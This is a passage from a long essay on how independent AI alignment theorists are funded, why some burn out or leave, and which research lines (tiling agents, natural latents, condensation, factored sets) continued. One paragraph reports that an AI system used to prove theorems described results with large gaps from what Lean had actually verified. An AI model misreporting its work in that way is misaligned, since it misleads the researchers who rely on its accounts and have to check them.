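| Always copies the first | 50% | 2 |

These cases are invented, so they don't show how often alignment funders agree. Funders' refusals can coincide without deliberate copying, because funders may read the same posts and ask the same few experts for references. They may also run short of money together, as they did after the FTX collapse, when a theorist with three possible funders could find all of them harder to persuade in the same month.

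A second funder is most useful when it has its own money and judges research differently. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes supported work that its managers could not follow, while Open Philanthropy later treated being unable to follow the work as a reason for caution. A theorist whose proposal confused one of them still had a reasonable chance with the other. If both had judged research the same way, having two funders would have protected the theorist only from a shortage of money at one of them.

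### Four years, nine of them paid months

*I'm leaving AI alignment* (Möhn, March 2020) describes what happened when Richard Möhn, an independent researcher, ran out of money. It appeared more than two and a half years before FTX collapsed, so the shortage that followed did not cause his difficulties. Most of his projects involved writing and testing software rather than agency theory, but he relied on the same kind of funding as agency theorists. Two of the field's small funders turned him down.

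Möhn had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, a city in southern Japan, supporting himself with part-time work for much of that time. Paul Christiano then paid for nine months of research between January 2019 and January 2020. When that funding ended, Möhn applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and to a fund run by the EA Foundation, and both turned him down. He knew of no other promising source of money, or of any alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

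He had settled on $5,000 a month. He wrote that this sounds like a lot to a student, but not to anyone who knows what software developers earn. He also had to pay his own social insurance, do his own accounts and set money aside for months without income.

Möhn called funding the main requirement because it made everything else possible. It gave him time to study and produce results, and it would have paid for travel to events where researchers get to know one another. He needed both results and relationships to win the next grant. Early in 2020 the AI Safety Camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself during the camp, from March to May. The camp might have given him the contacts he lacked.

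The lack of contacts also made him less confident in his work. When he wrote software he knew whether it worked, but research left him "full of doubt" about whether he was doing anything useful. He thought more feedback would help, but that getting it would again take time and relationships.

Möhn did not blame the funders. He wrote that his results had not been obviously good enough for Christiano to continue funding him, and that he had wasted time until he began tracking his hours. He held only a bachelor's degree and had tried to produce results before learning enough mathematics and machine learning. In later notes he added that he had moved between research areas too often to build experience in any of them. Two refusals in a row could therefore mean that the funders had independently noticed the same weaknesses. A researcher in his position would get no grant whatever the reason for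 the refusals, but a longer first grant would have helped only if he had used it to fill the gaps in his knowledge and experience.

The lack of a grant forced him to stop. He could have returned to part-time work and tried again, but he no longer wanted the career enough to spend more years qualifying for it. Four years of doing what he thought he should do had not succeeded, and he wanted to do something he enjoyed. He planned to look for software work but urged others to stay in alignment, and that autumn he still began coordinating applications for another AI Safety Camp.

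### Pizza deliveries between grants

A shorter account, *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, probably dates from the summer of 2023, because Lightspeed Grants had just turned down its author. The Long-Term Future Fund had paid the author to try out several alignment problems for two months. The author loved the work and called it "truly living the dream" to choose a problem every day that most academics would have to wait for tenure to pursue.

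The author's two-month grant gave them only one month to decide on a career and find someone to fund it. After one month they knew they wanted to continue and applied to Lightspeed. Lightspeed turned them down, which left them with no income until another funder agreed to support them. They signed up with a local food delivery service to pay the rent and planned to enter a machine learning competition for the prize money.

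In the first of these two months, the author worked alone at home and had trouble getting started, choosing between projects and knowing whether they had done enough for the day. They describe the guilt that can come with taking time off or feeling that one is wasting donors' money. In the second month, they rented or borrowed a desk in a local office for effective altruists. Colleagues there made the author take breaks, gave quick feedback and listened when they were stuck, which "made a lot of difference". Working there greatly eased their loneliness within weeks, though it did not help with living costs.

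Grants this short also deter some people from joining the field at all, and accounts of leaving it don't include them. In an online discussion the same year, a married software engineer with two children wrote that grants of six to twelve months were far too insecure for someone with so many obligations. On the assumptions used earlier, a single person needs $13,200 to get through one refusal when decisions take two months, and a parent with twice the living costs would need about twice as much.

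People far from the field's main offices may have both money worries and isolation, along with problems that neither caused. In *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (30 November 2026), makataomu describes trying to enter AI safety from a region with few other people in the field. The author had repeatedly treated signs of poor mental health as failures of discipline, and had put off writing about it for about six months, partly because powerful AI seemed so close. The depressive feelings and low self-esteem went back many years, and trying to break into the field may have made them worse, or easier to ignore, rather than caused them.

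### Burnout among people with salaries and company

Insecure grants may not be the main cause of burnout, since people with steady jobs also experience mental strain. *Are We Making a Monster?* (Lee Won-ji, 2026), a Korean news report based on a *Financial Times* story from September, describes several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute taking leave because of such strain. The institute tests the safety of the most advanced AI models, and the report connects the strain with studying the dangers of AI at close range. The employees had steady jobs and colleagues, so neither a missed grant nor solitary work is a likely explanation.

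Being around others in the field can make the problem worse. In August 2026, *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* described a summer at Constellation, an office in the San Francisco Bay Area used by many AI safety organisations. One resident arrived with good connections and a plan to change their life to work in the field, but burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Their working hours did not seem to explain the burnout. They already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area people discussed AI over lunch, at home and at parties.

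A senior programme manager told the essay's author that burnout could be high even among people who did not work the longest hours. Someone who believes their work might help prevent human extinction can always find a reason to do more. Some residents felt isolated even in this setting, and others had ordinary difficulties such as unclear instructions from senior colleagues. The author was unsure how common these problems were outside an unusually intense environment, and planned to have people in the field interviewed about their relationships with family and friends.

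The remedies for these forms of burnout can conflict. Möhn might have benefited from moving to a research hub if his family circumstances had allowed it, but the Constellation resident probably needed more time away from one. A two-year grant would have solved the food courier's problem but done little for someone frightened by AI.

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* argues that people also burn out partly because others rank them as researchers and advise them to leave alignment if they fall below some threshold. Its author thinks nobody should be confident in judging a person's potential after only one year, because there are almost certainly ways to improve that the person has not yet tried. An independent researcher on six-month grants has to pass at least one such judgement within that year. If they are refused, they lose their income and may also feel that their ability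 has been judged, even if the fund had only run out of money. For these researchers, it is hard to separate the strain of insecure income from the strain of being assessed.

### What the surveys measure

The most relevant recent survey is by Clearer Thinking, a company that makes psychological tools. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, discussed the results in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Respondents worked on AI safety, other threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes, and most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

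| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to their productivity | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |

Greenberg said that very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. The usual problem was long-lasting strain in people who kept working. "Burnout" could mean anything from losing motivation to being too stressed to function, so the 59% includes people in very different conditions.

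The respondents volunteered, and people who found the work hard may have been more likely to do so. Clearer Thinking's call for participants also invited people who had left such work, which should have reduced the opposite bias, though people who have left are less likely to see the invitation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the interview, mentions in her summary that some respondents became less anxious once they started doing something concrete about the problem. If that is common, a funding gap could take away both researchers' income and the work that eased their anxiety, though the survey did not test this.

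Broader surveys give a less worrying picture. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to a large 2022 survey of effective altruists thought their involvement had been neutral or good for their mental health. People who had a bad experience and left were again less likely to answer. The nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing created another survey to help shape the mental health programmes offered to effective altruists in 2026. Many effective altruists have ordinary jobs and give to charity, so neither survey is a good guide to life on research grants.

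The published results of these surveys do not separate independent researchers from employees, or theorists from experimentalists. The evidence that funding gaps cause burnout among independent researchers is therefore anecdotal. It comes from people who chose to write about their experience, and Möhn's account is unusual in covering several years.

A comparison with universities gives some indirect support. After the Clearer Thinking results appeared, one forum user cited a *Nature* survey in which 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The figure in Greenberg's sample was slightly lower, at 45%, though the questions differed. The user suspected that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers explained much of the distress in AI safety, and that people in the field might find it flattering to blame the importance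 of their work. Someone else replied that AI safety was comparatively well funded and lacked academia's insecurity, so similar levels of distress were evidence that thinking about catastrophe was a special burden.

Zsolt Kelly Bene disputed the claim about security. Many newcomers move between programmes that last a few months and have to apply for each one, while postdoctoral contracts usually last for years. In a group of 18 people whom MATS followed for five months after its extension programme, a third (about six people) were doing independent research and 17% (about three) were unemployed. The group is too small to estimate a rate for the field, but the figures suggest that gaps are a normal part of starting out, even for people who have passed a competitive selection.

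Bene did not deny that fear of AI contributes to distress, and thought tailored support could still be useful. But counselling and similar help must expand as more people need them, whereas changing how the field hires and funds people could help everyone at once. In the savings model, cutting each funder's decision time from two months to one would save a rejected researcher $8,800 without increasing any grant.

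## The case for and against the independent career

Richard Möhn gave up on alignment when his money ran out, and many others have come close. Whether funders should pay for more independent careers is a separate question, which depends on whether people do good theoretical work alone and who bears the loss when they don't.

### An immature field

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth argued that alignment has no paradigm, or shared set of concepts for deciding which questions to ask. He compared it to optics before Newton, when, according to Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. An institute may hire people to pursue an agenda that rests on the wrong concepts, while an independent researcher can start from different ones.

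Wentworth took the argument further in the comments under *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021), an essay that recommended textbooks, larger training programmes and bigger organisations. He replied that all of these required knowledge nobody had. He argued that a textbook writer would not know what to include, and that organisations could not absorb many more people because they did not yet know how to split the problem into parts people could work on in parallel.

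Another commenter in the same discussion compared research to a search, arguing that when nobody knows where the solution lies, it makes sense to look in many directions before going far in any of them. Researchers can start exploring without a textbook or a supervisor, and a standard supervisor might do harm by giving everyone the same way of seeing the problem. The commenter thought the field had already made this mistake by putting a lot of early effort into decision theory, a large part of agent foundations. But the commenter also said that a broad search works best for people with good intuitions about what is promising, and that beginners may learn more by following one direction chosen almost at random.

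That caveat narrows the case a good deal. Wentworth passed on a warning from Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who look for an untried direction end up in the most obvious one. Wentworth's remedy was to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he had done with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He was writing for people with roughly a graduate-level technical education. His argument is a good reason to fund a biologist with an unusual theory of agency, but a much weaker reason to fund a recent graduate who knows some programming and has read the same blogs as everyone else in the field.

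### Why the LTFF backed newcomers

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had other reasons for funding people who worked alone. Large funders rarely made grants small enough for a newcomer, and organisations were reluctant to take risks on new staff. In the fund's *Ask Us Anything*, a manager explained that dismissing people hurts morale, and that internships and probation periods take up supervisors' time. Organisations therefore often pass over applicants who might prove either excellent or poor. A grant gives these applicants time to produce work that employers can judge.

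This is a case for independence as a trial period, but the same manager had doubts about it as a career. They thought it was hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling argument that no organisation would suit the applicant. Some colleagues worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund long-term independence.

The fund also wanted to support researchers who could criticise AI companies. These companies employ many safety researchers, and anyone hoping to work at one has a reason not to criticise it. This is a good argument for funding from outside the companies, but a salaried post at a university or nonprofit would give researchers the same freedom.

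### Independent by default

The main objection to an independent career is that beginners often have to work without supervision. A researcher at the nonprofit FAR AI raised it in early 2023, in the comments under *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*. The researcher wrote that training programmes were bringing in many junior people but organisations could hire only a few of them each year, so independent research had become the default for the rest who wanted to stay in the field. The researcher expected some people to do it well but doubted that most could without supervision, and could think of no other field that left its beginners to work alone.

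Later figures support the claim about defaults. In July 2024, MATS surveyed 16 fellows towards the end of its four-month extension programme. Almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. By the five-month follow-up, a third were working independently, some while looking for a permanent post, and only one clearly had the safety organisation job they had planned for. None of those who wanted to do safety research at a leading AI company was clearly doing so, though one had joined such a company in a different role.

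It is harder to establish whether most people do badly alone. One reply to the FAR AI researcher pointed out that Einstein had his miracle year without supervision. But he also had a salary from the Swiss patent office in 1905 and was completing a doctorate, so his example supports research alongside a paid job at least as well as research on grants. Others have argued that the founders of today's alignment organisations had no alignment mentors either. That is true of these founders, who succeeded, but nobody has counted the people who tried and failed.

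The same reply made a better point, that most academic research comes to nothing too. If a few independents founded a paradigm, they could justify the cost of all the others. This reasoning is sound for a funder, who can make a hundred grants and rely on the best three, but each researcher has only one career. A mediocre doctorate at least comes with a title, while the FAR AI researcher thought that a couple of unproductive independent years would look poor on a CV.

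In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 82% considered their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Respondents had applied to a mentorship programme, so they were likely to value mentorship. Still, the figure for peers suggests that a shared office could supply much of what independents lack, at a lower cost than a senior researcher's time. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the connections made at MATS had made a world of difference.

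### Years of training, months of money

A theorist may need years to become good at the work, but a grant usually lasts for months. In the 2021 discussion, a researcher with a year or two of funding argued that paying for single projects makes little sense here, because it relies on people leaving their careers for a year, completing a project and going back. In practice, they may need a year of study before they can start, and may be unable to return to their old career after two years away. The researcher thought a first grant was quite easy to get, but saw no plan for long-term support except a job at a laboratory.

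The researcher jacquesthibs, who had been in the field for a year, wrote in early 2023 that stable, long-term funding mattered "by far above all else". In response to such complaints, Akash Wasil pointed out that many doctoral programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants. He thought money for independent research was still easier to get in alignment than in almost any other field. He also guessed that the best junior researchers could lead a team after a year or two of working on their own.

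Wasil's first point is about entering the field, whereas jacquesthibs worried about staying in it. Even if Wasil was right about the best juniors, someone on six-month grants would need one to three renewals to get that far. A doctoral student faces worse odds, but only once, and then usually has several years of support.

Short grants can also discourage researchers from helping one another. The researcher in the 2021 discussion often had ideas for courses, mentoring and other projects that people across the field said they wanted. But each project would have taken time away from research, and the next grant application would be judged on research. The researcher had kept up a few small efforts and dropped the larger ones. If others reasoned the same way, the grant system made mentors scarcer.

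### Funding people on trust

Grantmakers who cannot assess a theory tend to judge the person proposing it. *How to turn money into AI safety?* describes how they look at credentials and earlier work and ask experts they trust. A newcomer with a good idea but without these may show ability in other ways, which a busy grantmaker has no time to interpret. The essay describes a hypothetical funder who could talk to an applicant every day for a week. The LTFF had about three hours for each application. A stranger whose theory was as hard to follow as Vanessa Kosoy's would not have had Kosoy's references.

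Wentworth told outsiders that they could publish their thinking and let funders read it. This route is open to anyone with the time, but it can change what people write. He warned that if donors poured money into many small projects without knowing what good work looked like, researchers would try to impress whoever made the decisions. Another commenter thought scarcity was the greater danger, because applicants learn from each rejection to guess what funders like. On this view, more money and fewer rejections should leave people freer to follow their own judgement.

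Both effects are plausible, but the second depends on the number of applicants staying about the same. When the FTX Future Fund was giving money away freely in 2022, applications to the LTFF also rose. More funding will reduce rejections only if it grows faster than the number of applicants it attracts.

A third commenter wanted funders to check applicants less and support almost anyone honest, arguing that good work would stand out and the rest would be forgotten. The reply was that alignment has no reliable measure of good work. The usual substitutes are forum votes and praise from well-known researchers, which applicants would try to win.

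Fellowships offer newcomers a way to earn trust. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 30 said the programme had strengthened their CV and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. But competition for places has grown. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, once put its acceptance rate at about 15%. For the summer of 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers, or about 5%. Some of the selection that used to happen when people applied for grants now happens earlier, when they apply for fellowships.

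### The alternatives compared

The other ways to support a theorist differ mainly in who loses if the research fails, who chooses the problem and how long the money lasts.

| Route | Who bears the risk | Who sets the agenda | How long support lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small individual grant | Researcher | Researcher | Usually months |
| Fellowship | Programme at first, then the fellow | Fellow and mentor | About three months, sometimes with an extension |
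| Small new organisation | Funder, founders and staff | Founders | Perhaps a year at first |
| Umbrella body | Researcher | Researcher | As long as the researcher's own grants |
| Doctorate | Shared with the university | Student and supervisor | Several years |
| Laboratory job | Mostly the employer | Mostly the employer | Open-ended, while priorities last |
| Research beside a paid job | Researcher, who risks spare time | Researcher | As long as the job |
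| Reader donations | Researcher | Researcher | Month to month |

Refine, an incubator that Shimi ran at the AI company Conjecture in 2022, came closest to Wentworth's ideal. It paid aspiring independent researchers for three months to develop their own agendas, whereas most programmes had newcomers work on a mentor's agenda. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi explained that feedback in the field comes mainly from other researchers, and that beginners usually don't know any. Refine ended after one cohort. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* explains that a version fully aimed at its goal would have taken more effort, and that MATS was already doing well at scaling up.

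PIBBSS, which recruits people from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature, began with a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021 grant recommendations* include $305,000 for it. In January 2024 PIBBSS also started hosting several full-time research affiliates for longer periods, which a theorist might prefer. The 2024 fellows were more senior than the 2023 fellows and worked more with current machine learning systems, but PIBBSS said it still needed to provide more structured support after the fellowship.

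MATS pays better than many grants while it lasts. Its summer 2026 fellows were to receive $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals, and could apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. AFFINE's month-long seminar is more like an introduction than a job.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, called independent research a "band-aid" in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). In his experience, hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and women were less willing to than men, though he had only anecdotal evidence for this. He wanted funders to give each group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 for about a year. If a group failed, he argued, its members would have learned something and could look for work elsewhere.

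Hobbhahn admitted that he was biased, and his proposal would cost much more than the system he criticised. Five people at the lowest rate would need $500,000, as much as 13 average LTFF grants in 2022. The proposal also fits experimental work better than theory. Some critics thought the field lacked research agendas, not organisations. Hobbhahn answered that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's studies, but theorists of agency have few studies to repeat. They could still share an office and criticise each other's proofs, which is roughly what MIRI's former researchers hoped to do.

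An umbrella body takes over researchers' paperwork and leaves them free to choose their problems, but it doesn't make their grants last longer. Some national effective altruism groups, including EA Germany, also act as the formal employer of people whose salaries come from grants, according to *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*. This can spare them some of the administration of self-employment that Möhn had to handle in Japan. Magdalena Wache thanked JJ Hepburn's AI Safety Support for its fiscal sponsorship and free health coaching, which she found "super helpful".

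A doctorate offers the longest support a beginner can expect, provided a supervisor will accept the topic. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher David Krueger reports a common belief that serious work on the latest models has to happen in industry, although some company employees have little more access than academics do. Theorists who work with definitions and proofs can mostly do without such access. The slow pace of academic publishing is a bigger problem for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

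A laboratory takes on nearly all the financial risk and in return decides what most of its staff work on. Wasil feared that if independent funding became scarce, people would join AI companies even when this was not the best option for them, and would then find it harder to judge those companies impartially.

Steven Byrnes did alignment research as a hobby while working full-time, before he found a grant. John Wentworth cites him as proof that people can get into the field without claiming to solve its biggest problems, and Byrnes told modest readers, "don't let John scare you off". Someone with a full-time job can be refused a grant and still pay the rent. But progress is slow, and the route is hardly open to a parent whose evenings are already full.

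Donations from readers free a researcher from grant committees, but they depend on an audience. Robert Miles's videos about alignment were averaging 107,000 views by 2021, an audience few theorists of agency will ever match. Even so, his Patreon supporters gave him about $12,000 a year, less than a seventh of what Wentworth expected to earn from grants in 2021.

### What became of grantees and fellows

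For years, hardly anyone checked what small grants had achieved. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the recipients of 23 grants at least two years after the award and was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done so.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Below hopes | 3 | $80,000 |
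| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere reviewed 23 grants, leaving out five others because of conflicts of interest. Of the 17 he could judge, 11 did at least as well as expected. Including the six he couldn't judge, the share is between 48% and 74%. The recipients of those six had left little trace online, but when Sempere followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The 23 grants also included Miles's videos and a community centre in Moscow, so these figures don't give a success rate for researchers, let alone theorists.

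Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better. This suggests that people should first work unpaid to show what they can do, then get a grant. That would protect funders from many failures by passing the early risk to newcomers, but it would also shut out those who cannot afford to do so.

Fellows have received more attention than grantees. The 2024 survey was answered by 72 people, or 46% of those who had attended the first four programmes. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment and 29% were researching it independently. If nobody else who attended was still in the field, the combined share would fall from 78% to 36%. One respondent wrote that working on short-term grants had proved "too stressful". Another was doing a form of agent foundations with MIRI's team, which closed that June, soon after the survey.

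For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He produced the estimate quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of the field, and warned readers to treat it as a rough indication. The sample omits people who never listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field probably had less reason to list it. Clay also found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship, perhaps because they needed more training or had found nothing more permanent.

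MATS also gives a figure of about 80% for its own alumni. Its analysts considered the 2025 survey an upper bound on the programme's effect, because the most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer. A theorist who gave up agent foundations to test language models would count as a success in all of these figures. PIBBSS, the fellowship in Clay's data whose approach is closest to theory, contributed only 31 profiles.

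The surveys cover only people whom a programme had accepted, so they leave out the roughly 2,000 applicants MATS turned down for the summer of 2026 alone. Kidd argued that the fair comparison is with junior researchers who apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He thought many of the applicants MATS rejected were very capable and had no better option.

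## Which lines of research stalled and which continued

A researcher can stay in the field but drop the problem they came to work on, so this section classifies lines of research separately from careers. A line continued if its authors published on it in 2025 or 2026. It moved if other people took it up, slowed if output fell, and stopped if nothing followed. A line can both continue and move. These categories don't imply a cause. Money may have run out, the author may have changed their mind, or an employer may have made the decision.

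The test detects activity, which is easier to see than success. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of research agendas, also warns that "activity is not the same as progress".

### When one agent can trust another

Abram Demski's main programme, tiling agents, continues MIRI's original research into when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its safety properties. A property tiles if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, so the property repeats over time like a tile across a floor. In a comment under *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski explained that the hard part is trusting a successor that the agent cannot predict in detail, rather than copying the property.

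The Löbian obstacle blocks this kind of trust for agents that rely on formal proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketched proofs for agents that follow updateless decision theory. They choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing what situation they would face.

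The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows why such agents might not rewrite themselves. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An agent that decides based on its current knowledge will refuse once the coin lands heads, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. An updateless agent would already pay, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

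The proof is short if the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. For every plan that includes self-modification, some other plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the self-modifying plan cannot be better. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying. Nobody could build a powerful agent that works everything out in advance, and an agent that did so would have no later self whose decisions it needed to trust.

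The main theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time. Under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to its best ordinary action.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action changes the agent's response in exactly one other situation and cannot force further modifications. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as looking the same from outside and making that response freely. |
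| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its own choice of the best response to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name now. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response it will judge best by itself is also best in combination with its present action. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent knows the rule it follows, though not which actions the rule will produce. |

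Fairness implies that forcing a later response is worth no more than making that response freely, and so no more than the best available pair of present and later actions. The third and fourth assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least that well if it leaves the choice to its later self. The fifth implies that the agent knows its later self will choose in this way, so the agent gains nothing by forcing the response.

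The agent in this theorem trusts a later self without knowing exactly what that self will do, unlike the agent that plans everything at once. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had set this requirement for tiling results in 2013. The theorem needs its third assumption to meet the requirement. Demski and colleagues compare that assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost defeats the purpose. They also call the limits on self-modification severe. A realistic theorem would have to cover agents with limited computing power, whose early beliefs can be almost arbitrary because they have not had time to think. Demski and Martín Soto had tried to adapt updateless decision theory to such agents in 2023, but their version was "not a very good one".

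Demski then changed direction. He told applicants in MATS's *Abram Demski* that he had given less priority to perfecting decision theory and wanted to model something closer to what happens in leading AI companies. His new model uses two logical inductors, systems that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them by thinking longer. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress in AI. He is asking when the first should trust the second. He gave a research reason for the change and did not mention money.

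*What comes with cheap math*, a mid-2026 post almost certainly by Demski, reports on the same project. He and Anson Berns had spent two months on it with AI systems, mainly Claude Opus 4.8. They took a criterion for trustworthiness from *Deference Done Better*, a work on when to defer to someone else's judgement, and translated it to logical inductors. Berns concentrated on negative results and the post's author on positive ones. They had the AI check its proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, but the author had not yet read the formal theorem statements. Several times he had found large gaps between what the AI described and what Lean had verified.

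Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit the world. The author listed several ways his did not, including that the model ignores updatelessness and self-fulfilling prophecies and covers only the choice of a goal for the AI, not whether training would instil it. He was rewriting the results by hand before publishing them properly. He also thought that impressive mathematics would become a weaker sign of careful thought now that AI can produce it on request. That would hurt newcomers without references, because difficult public work was one of their few ways to earn a funder's confidence.

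By the test, this line of research continued. MIRI's decision to close the team slowed it in 2024, and Demski later chose to change its emphasis.

### Concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is about whether different minds will arrive at the same concepts. People who want an AI system to avoid harming anyone need its concept of harm to match theirs. Good predictions alone do not show that the concepts match, because two systems can make identical predictions while using completely different concepts internally.

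Wentworth was already pursuing this question as an independent researcher in 2021. By the end of 2023 he and David Lorell had narrowed it to natural latents. A latent is a quantity that a model infers instead of observing directly. It is natural for a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know the latent, the observations are independent of one another.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from any one of the observations.

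Temperature is a natural latent for distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer in any region gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the motion of molecules in one region gives no further information about molecules in another.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for translation. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

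One half of the proof uses the fact that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent. This includes Alice's latent, because either observation determines it. For the other half, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observation by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still holds approximately when there are small errors. If each observation leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's latent, so does Bob's latent. But natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists for X₁ and X₂ only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observations are independent given that shared value. The theorem also assumes that the two agents divide the world into the same observations. It therefore gives conditions under which translation must work, but does not establish how many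 human concepts meet them.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses the same question from a different starting point. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it helps to put that material in a separate notebook tagged for both subjects. If each subject's notebook repeated it, the clerk would have to fetch it twice for a visitor who asked about both.

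Ordinary data compression makes the whole library as short as possible, even if that makes individual answers hard to find. Condensation keeps the amount that must be read for each answer small, which requires dividing the library into meaningful parts. The mathematical version replaces notebooks with latents and length with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A condensation is perfect if the amount that must be read for every set of questions equals the joint entropy of the answers, the minimum possible.

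*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* sets out Eisenstat's main agreement theorem, which compares two perfect condensations of the same variables. For any group of those variables, each condensation has a collection of latents that serve exactly that group or a larger group containing it. The theorem states that each condensation's collection is a function of the other's. Two people who organise their knowledge perfectly can therefore translate between their concepts piece by piece. A further theorem bounds how much the translation loses when the condensations are imperfect.

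Perfection is hard to achieve because any single variable that a latent is used for must be enough to determine the latent. The same summary illustrates this with 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters. One point indicates roughly, but not exactly, where its cluster's centre is, so a model built from cluster centres scores well without being perfect. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does badly, because answering a question about a late point requires information about all the points before it.

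This summary came out of a research residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad, an organisation that supports mathematical work on alignment. It proves that anyone with an approximate natural latent can construct an approximate condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation yields many natural latents, though some satisfy only a weaker form of redundancy. The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's.

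Both lines therefore continued, and people other than their originators were now proving results about them. Demski wrote a second post, *Condensation and relevance*, after conversations with Eisenstat. Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper is their most recent known result on natural latents, so the evidence that this line continued in 2026 comes from other people's use of the idea. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists separate support for Wentworth, Lorell and Eisenstat. SFF took over a role that the Long-Term Future Fund had played for Wentworth, and its support for Eisenstat followed MIRI's withdrawal.

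### Factored sets after MIRI

Scott Garrabrant's best-known work since *Embedded Agency* also concerns structure shared by different descriptions of the world. In 2021 he introduced finite factored sets, a way to study cause and time without first deciding which variables are basic. For example, the possible outcomes of rolling two dice form a set with two factors, one for each die. A variable's history is the smallest collection of factors that determines it. The first die's history contains only that die, while the total's history contains both dice. Because the first die's history lies inside the total's, the first die comes before the total.

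*Natural abstractions*, a page of 2025 data from Shallow Review, includes a paper on factored space models by Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Eisenstat and Holger Dell. They proved that these models capture every independence that does not depend on particular probabilities. In the simplest case, two variables are independent under every distribution that treats the factors as independent if and only if their histories have no factor in common. The two dice are independent however they are loaded. The first die and the total share a factor, so they are dependent for some dice, including fair ones.

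The usual diagrams of cause and effect don't work well with variables like the total, which other variables determine exactly. This approach handles them better. Such variables are common when one description of the world summarises another, as temperature summarises the motion of molecules.

This paper appeared in December 2024, six months after Garrabrant left MIRI, and most of the work probably dates from before the team closed. No later paper on factored sets under Garrabrant's name is known. This line of research therefore slowed, and MIRI's decision to close the team is the most likely cause, because Garrabrant lost both a salary and a group of colleagues. Garrabrant may instead have moved to other problems, or kept working without publishing. MIRI kept its research private for years, so a lack of publications is weak evidence about what its former staff are doing.

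### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

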